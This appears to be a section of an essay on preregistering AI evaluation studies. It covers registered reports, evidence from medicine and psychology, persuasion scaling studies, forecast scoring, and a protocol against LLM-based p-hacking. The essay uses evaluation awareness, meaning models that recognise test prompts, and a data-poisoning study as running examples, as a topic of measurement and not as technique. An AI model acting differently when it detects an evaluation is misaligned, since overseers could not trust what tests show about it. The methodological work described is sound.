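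Most of this takes little extra work once the researchers have scored the models. Refitting a curve to 15 points takes seconds, and one table could hold all the scores. Bowen and colleagues, for example, could have completed the comparison with and without Gemma-2 in their poisoning study by adding one more row of coefficients for each data set.

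## Fixing the analysis before the results are known

An analyst who reports many fits still chooses which ones to list, usually after seeing the scores. Preregistration removes more of this freedom. Before they know the results, researchers write down their hypotheses, their rules for handling data and their planned analysis. They deposit this plan with a service that timestamps it, such as the Open Science Framework (OSF) or AsPredicted. They can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which analyses they had planned.

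In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods to a journal, which has them reviewed and accepts the study before its results exist, so disappointing results cannot prevent publication. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces the idea to the mid-1970s, when Martin Johnson introduced an early form of it at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

### A plan for a size trend

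The table is a short example of what a preregistration for a risk trend could contain.

| Choice | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Probe scores for evaluation awareness rise with model size across families |
| Models | All instruction-tuned models from eight named families, each with at least three sizes |
| Exclusions | Drop a family only if its developer admits training on the test prompts, or if the code cannot run on it. Decide this for all eight before scoring any |
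| Score | AUROC on 200 prompts, at the layer that did best on 200 others |
| Curve | A straight line for each family, with AUROC against the base-10 logarithm of size. Every family counts equally |
| Test | Claim a general rise only if the 95% interval for the average slope, with the eight slopes as the data, lies above zero |
| Stopping point | Score every model once, then fit. Add no models afterwards |
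| A family that runs the other way | Keep it in the main result and name it in the abstract. Run any extra checks on all eight families. Label any fit without it post hoc |

Suppose the AUROC rises by 0.05 per tenfold increase in size in seven families and falls by 0.05 in the eighth. The average slope is 0.038, with an interval from 0.008 to 0.067, so the researchers can claim a general rise without excluding any family. If the AUROC falls in two of the eight families, the average is 0.025, the interval runs from −0.014 to 0.064, and the claim fails. The number of families matters as much as the rule for handling them, because with only four families, a single reversal would defeat the claim.

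A plan also needs a rule for near misses. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares language models with vision models, lists the outcome of every registered prediction, including the failures. If a clear trend misses its registered threshold, the paper reports both the failed test and the size of the trend.

### Whether registration changes results

Some striking evidence for fixing the analysis in advance comes from medicine. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials had registered before publication, which required them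 to declare a main outcome, and none of the earlier trials had.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, about half might have reported a success, close to the earlier rate. This is better evidence than the fall from 57% to 8%, because much else changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin found that the trials used placebos about as often in both periods, but they acknowledge that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. They also say they cannot show that registration caused the fall. Since every unregistered trial is in one period and every registered trial in the other, these data cannot separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes between the periods. Twelve of the later trials were first funded before the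 1997 law that created the registry, so they must have registered after work had begun.

In psychology, researchers have compared papers from the same era. *Preregistration in practice* summarises three such studies:

| Study | Positive results with preregistration | Positive results without it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | 48% | 66% |
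| Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |

Schäfer and Schwarz also found a median effect size of 0.16 in preregistered papers and 0.36 in the others. All three differences are in the expected direction, but researchers choose whether to preregister and may do so more often when the answer is uncertain. The gap between 44% and 96% overstates what fixing the analysis would achieve alone, because it also includes the effect of guaranteed publication. That effect can be large. According to *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research*, 98% of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48% of negative ones.

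### When the paper departs from the plan

A preregistration protects readers only if someone compares it with the paper. In 2023, Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that new findings in social psychology replicate well if researchers follow good practices. They had discovered and replicated 16 such findings over six years, and UC Santa Barbara listed preregistration among the practices they had used. Bak-Coleman and Devezer then published a critique. After investigating for more than seven months, the journal retracted the paper in September 2024 (Jessica, 2024, *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*).

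*An own-goal in replication science* (2024) quotes the retraction notice, which cites a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the retracted article had said these were preregistered. The notice also says that the researchers chose outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data. The retraction does not establish that the 16 findings were false. But the article passed peer review with an incorrect statement about its plan, so the word "preregistered" in an abstract is weak evidence until someone has read the plan.

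Several AI evaluations from 2026 disclose where they departed from their registered analyses. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of how often language models leave out clinical information, has a table that compares each registered analysis with the one actually run. The registered plan was to exclude empty outputs, but *IatroBench* instead gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs an omission score of 4. Under the registered rule, five of the six models pass the test for the predicted omission and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08). The table also discloses that a planned check of one scorer against physicians was skipped.

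Mistakes can also happen at registration. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) uploaded an outdated draft of its plan to OSF, which does not allow later changes. But the draft had the same hypotheses and analysis model as the final plan, which had been locked in the paper's code repository on the same day.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) follows a much stricter rule, under which any recorded deviation makes every claim "descriptive only", and applies it to its own fourth study. The rule stops researchers from deciding afterwards which deviations matter, but also gives them a reason not to record small ones. For risk trends, a table like the one in *IatroBench* seems better because it shows readers the result under both the planned and the actual analysis.

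### Preregistered trends in persuasion

Researchers have already preregistered analyses of risk trends for political persuasion. In April and May 2024, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues surveyed 25,982 US adults on policy issues for *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). Most of them first read a short message by one of 24 language models. The researchers had preregistered fitting a straight line relating a model's persuasive effect to the logarithm of its parameter count. The effect rose by 1.26 percentage points per unit of the natural logarithm, or 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size.

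The smallest model, Pythia-70M, was an outlier, and readers were much more likely to recognise its messages as written by AI. Hackenburg and colleagues kept it in the main analysis and reported that the result held without it. The result also held after they adjusted for model family. They had fine-tuned the 22 open-weight models on the same data, which removed one source of differences between developers.

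The choice of curve was less settled. The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), compared the line only with versions that added a quadratic or cubic term. The journal article also compared five curves, and labelled this comparison exploratory because it was not in the plan. An S-shaped log-logistic curve fitted best, with an AIC 9 points below the registered line's, though the average errors in predicting a held-out model were similar (1.40 and 1.47 points). The largest models tested were assumed to have 300 billion parameters. For a model 100 times larger, the log-logistic curve predicts a gain of 1.25 points, while a power law predicts as much as 5.

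The slope from the registered analysis implies a gain of 5.8 points over the same range. The abstract's conclusion that making models several orders of magnitude larger may add little persuasiveness therefore depends on the exploratory curve. That curve is plausible, since the largest models already wrote coherent messages on the right topic every time and could not improve in that respect. But the preregistration covers only the finding that larger models persuaded more, not the forecast.

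The next project had a better plan for choosing the curve. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between language models and 76,977 UK adults. The researchers preregistered both a straight line and a flexible curve, and planned to compare how well each predicted held-out results. The flexible curve was not significantly better, so they used the line, which rose by 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training compute (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

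They then split the models in a way they had not registered. The slope was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25) among models they had tuned themselves with one recipe, and 0.32 (−1.18 to 1.85) among models tuned by their developers. One reason was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for an August 2024 version with the same estimated compute. The March version also moved opinions more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably larger. The researchers kept all of these models in the registered fit and discussed the anomaly.

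The method for calculating the registered slope was chosen before the results were known, but the slope still combines the effects of compute and developers' training. People mostly use models tuned by their developers, so the slope of 0.32 and its wide interval may be the better guide to future products. The steeper slope of 1.83 comes entirely from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 3 series, which are too few families to support a claim about models in general.

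### Plans for machine-learning studies

Two workshops at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in 2020 and 2021, reviewed proposals before the authors had run their experiments. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) proposed a two-stage template in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*. Before training a model, researchers register the question, the outcome, the data filters, the measure of success and the baselines. They register again before using the test data.

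Hofman and colleagues illustrate why the first stage matters with an earlier study of how often people share social media posts. A model that predicted whether a post would get at least 10 shares was nearly 100% accurate, because few posts get that many, while a model that predicted the number of shares had an R-squared of about 0.35. An analyst who tried both could publish the first as a success and discard the second. After machine-learning researchers tried the template on an example problem, Hofman and colleagues concluded that several of the researchers might have produced biased estimates without it.

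Registering the analysis in two stages would also suit a risk trend. Researchers could register the score and exclusion rules before measuring anything, fit curves to the smaller models' results, and then register one curve and its forecast before scoring the largest.

A plan should also identify each model exactly, since a developer can change the model behind a name. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) registered exact version names for three commercial models. Its program checked the name after every call and stopped if it differed from the registered one.

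### Scores that anyone can look up

Ordinary preregistration works because the data do not exist yet. But a researcher can privately test a public model at any time and then register a plan that fits the results. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a timestamp cannot rule this out.

Researchers who have not yet run any experiments may still know published results that could bias their plans. Anyone planning a study of evaluation awareness can read that scores rise with size in Gemma 3 but not in Qwen 2.5, and this can influence which models they include. Disclosing such knowledge is a partial solution. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), for example, disclosed in its registration that the accuracy of one model on two benchmarks was already known.

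Thomas and colleagues propose a stronger solution, which is to register the analysis and a rule for which models are eligible, then run the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models read food diaries for two consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time, so they counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 cases. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on up to 20 models. With the next model, 32 of 44 false effects (73%) disappeared on the diary task, as did 17 of 23 on the other task, spotting AI-written reviews.

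The researchers followed their own advice and registered the test on 25 March 2026, six days before Grok 4.20 came out. Six of the seven false effects from the previous model disappeared in the new one. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for that proportion runs from about 49% to 97%.

A fair coin gives at least 53 heads in 100 tosses about 31% of the time, so a false effect due to luck alone would disappear in about 69% of retests, close to the 73% observed in the diary result. This supports the protocol as a defence against lucky findings, but it provides little evidence about prompts that truly bias a model, which might bias the next model too.

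One new model adds only one point to a size trend, so analysts would have to wait for new families. In the example plan, "eight named families" would become "the next eight open-weight families released with at least three sizes".

### Dated forecasts

Researchers can also publish a forecast for models that do not exist yet and score it when they appear. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did this in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) for tasks where abilities had seemed to emerge suddenly. They collected results for 77 open models from 21 families, fitted curves to the weaker ones, and registered the formulas in May 2024. By 1 September they had results for 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the formulas had predicted their performance well.

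Their curves predict a model's performance on harder tasks from three numbers that summarise its results on standard benchmarks, rather than directly from its size. This helps to combine model families that get different results from the same compute. But the forecaster needs a new model's benchmark results first, so these curves alone cannot predict a risk years ahead.

A forecast for a risk trend should state the quantity, the eligible models, the closing date, a range and the probability that the range is right. For example: "In the first eligible family released before the end of 2027, the AUROC will rise by between 0 and 0.08 per tenfold increase in size (80% probability)." One way to score such a range is to add its width to a penalty for missing:

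score = width + (2/α) × distance outside the range

Here α is the stated chance of a miss, 0.2, so the penalty is 10 times the distance. Lower scores are better. If the true slope is 0.01, the range from 0 to 0.08 scores 0.08, while a narrower range from 0.03 to 0.05 scores 0.02 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.22. If the true slope is 0.04, the narrower range scores better, with 0.02 against 0.08. A forecaster therefore cannot score well by giving a range so wide that it is almost certain to contain the true slope.

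One forecast proves little, because an 80% range should miss one time in five. But a public forecast is useful even when it fails, because readers can see how far off it was. Cotra's forecast of time horizons for the end of 2026, for example, was already too low by November.

### Objections and replies

Registration slows research. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of 10 days for the next eligible model. That is a short wait for a study of one model, but waiting for eight new families could take many months, a serious delay if a developer needs the answer now. The team could immediately publish its fit to existing models, label it exploratory, and attach a dated forecast.

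Waiting for a new model is not enough without registering the analysis. Four of the six models released after Thomas and colleagues registered their analysis gave a false effect under at least one of their 11 combinations, so a researcher free to search would usually have found a false effect.

A preregistration allows analyses outside the plan, provided the researchers label them. In the persuasion studies, some of the most useful results came from such analyses. Some researchers also worry that fixed plans discourage exploration. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity.

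A more serious objection is that researchers may commit to a bad plan. They might register a straight-line fit for a trend that has another shape, or a scorer that misreads refusals. Trying the plan on older models first will catch some of these errors. If a flaw appears later, the researchers should leave the original plan unchanged, as the physics study promised to do, and report a corrected analysis beside the registered one.

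Someone could register many plans privately and publish only the one that worked. With ten independent plans, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one would succeed by luck 40% of the time. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans and OSF makes registrations public after an embargo, but neither would stop someone who used several services. A single public registry for AI evaluations would make the unreported plans easier to find.
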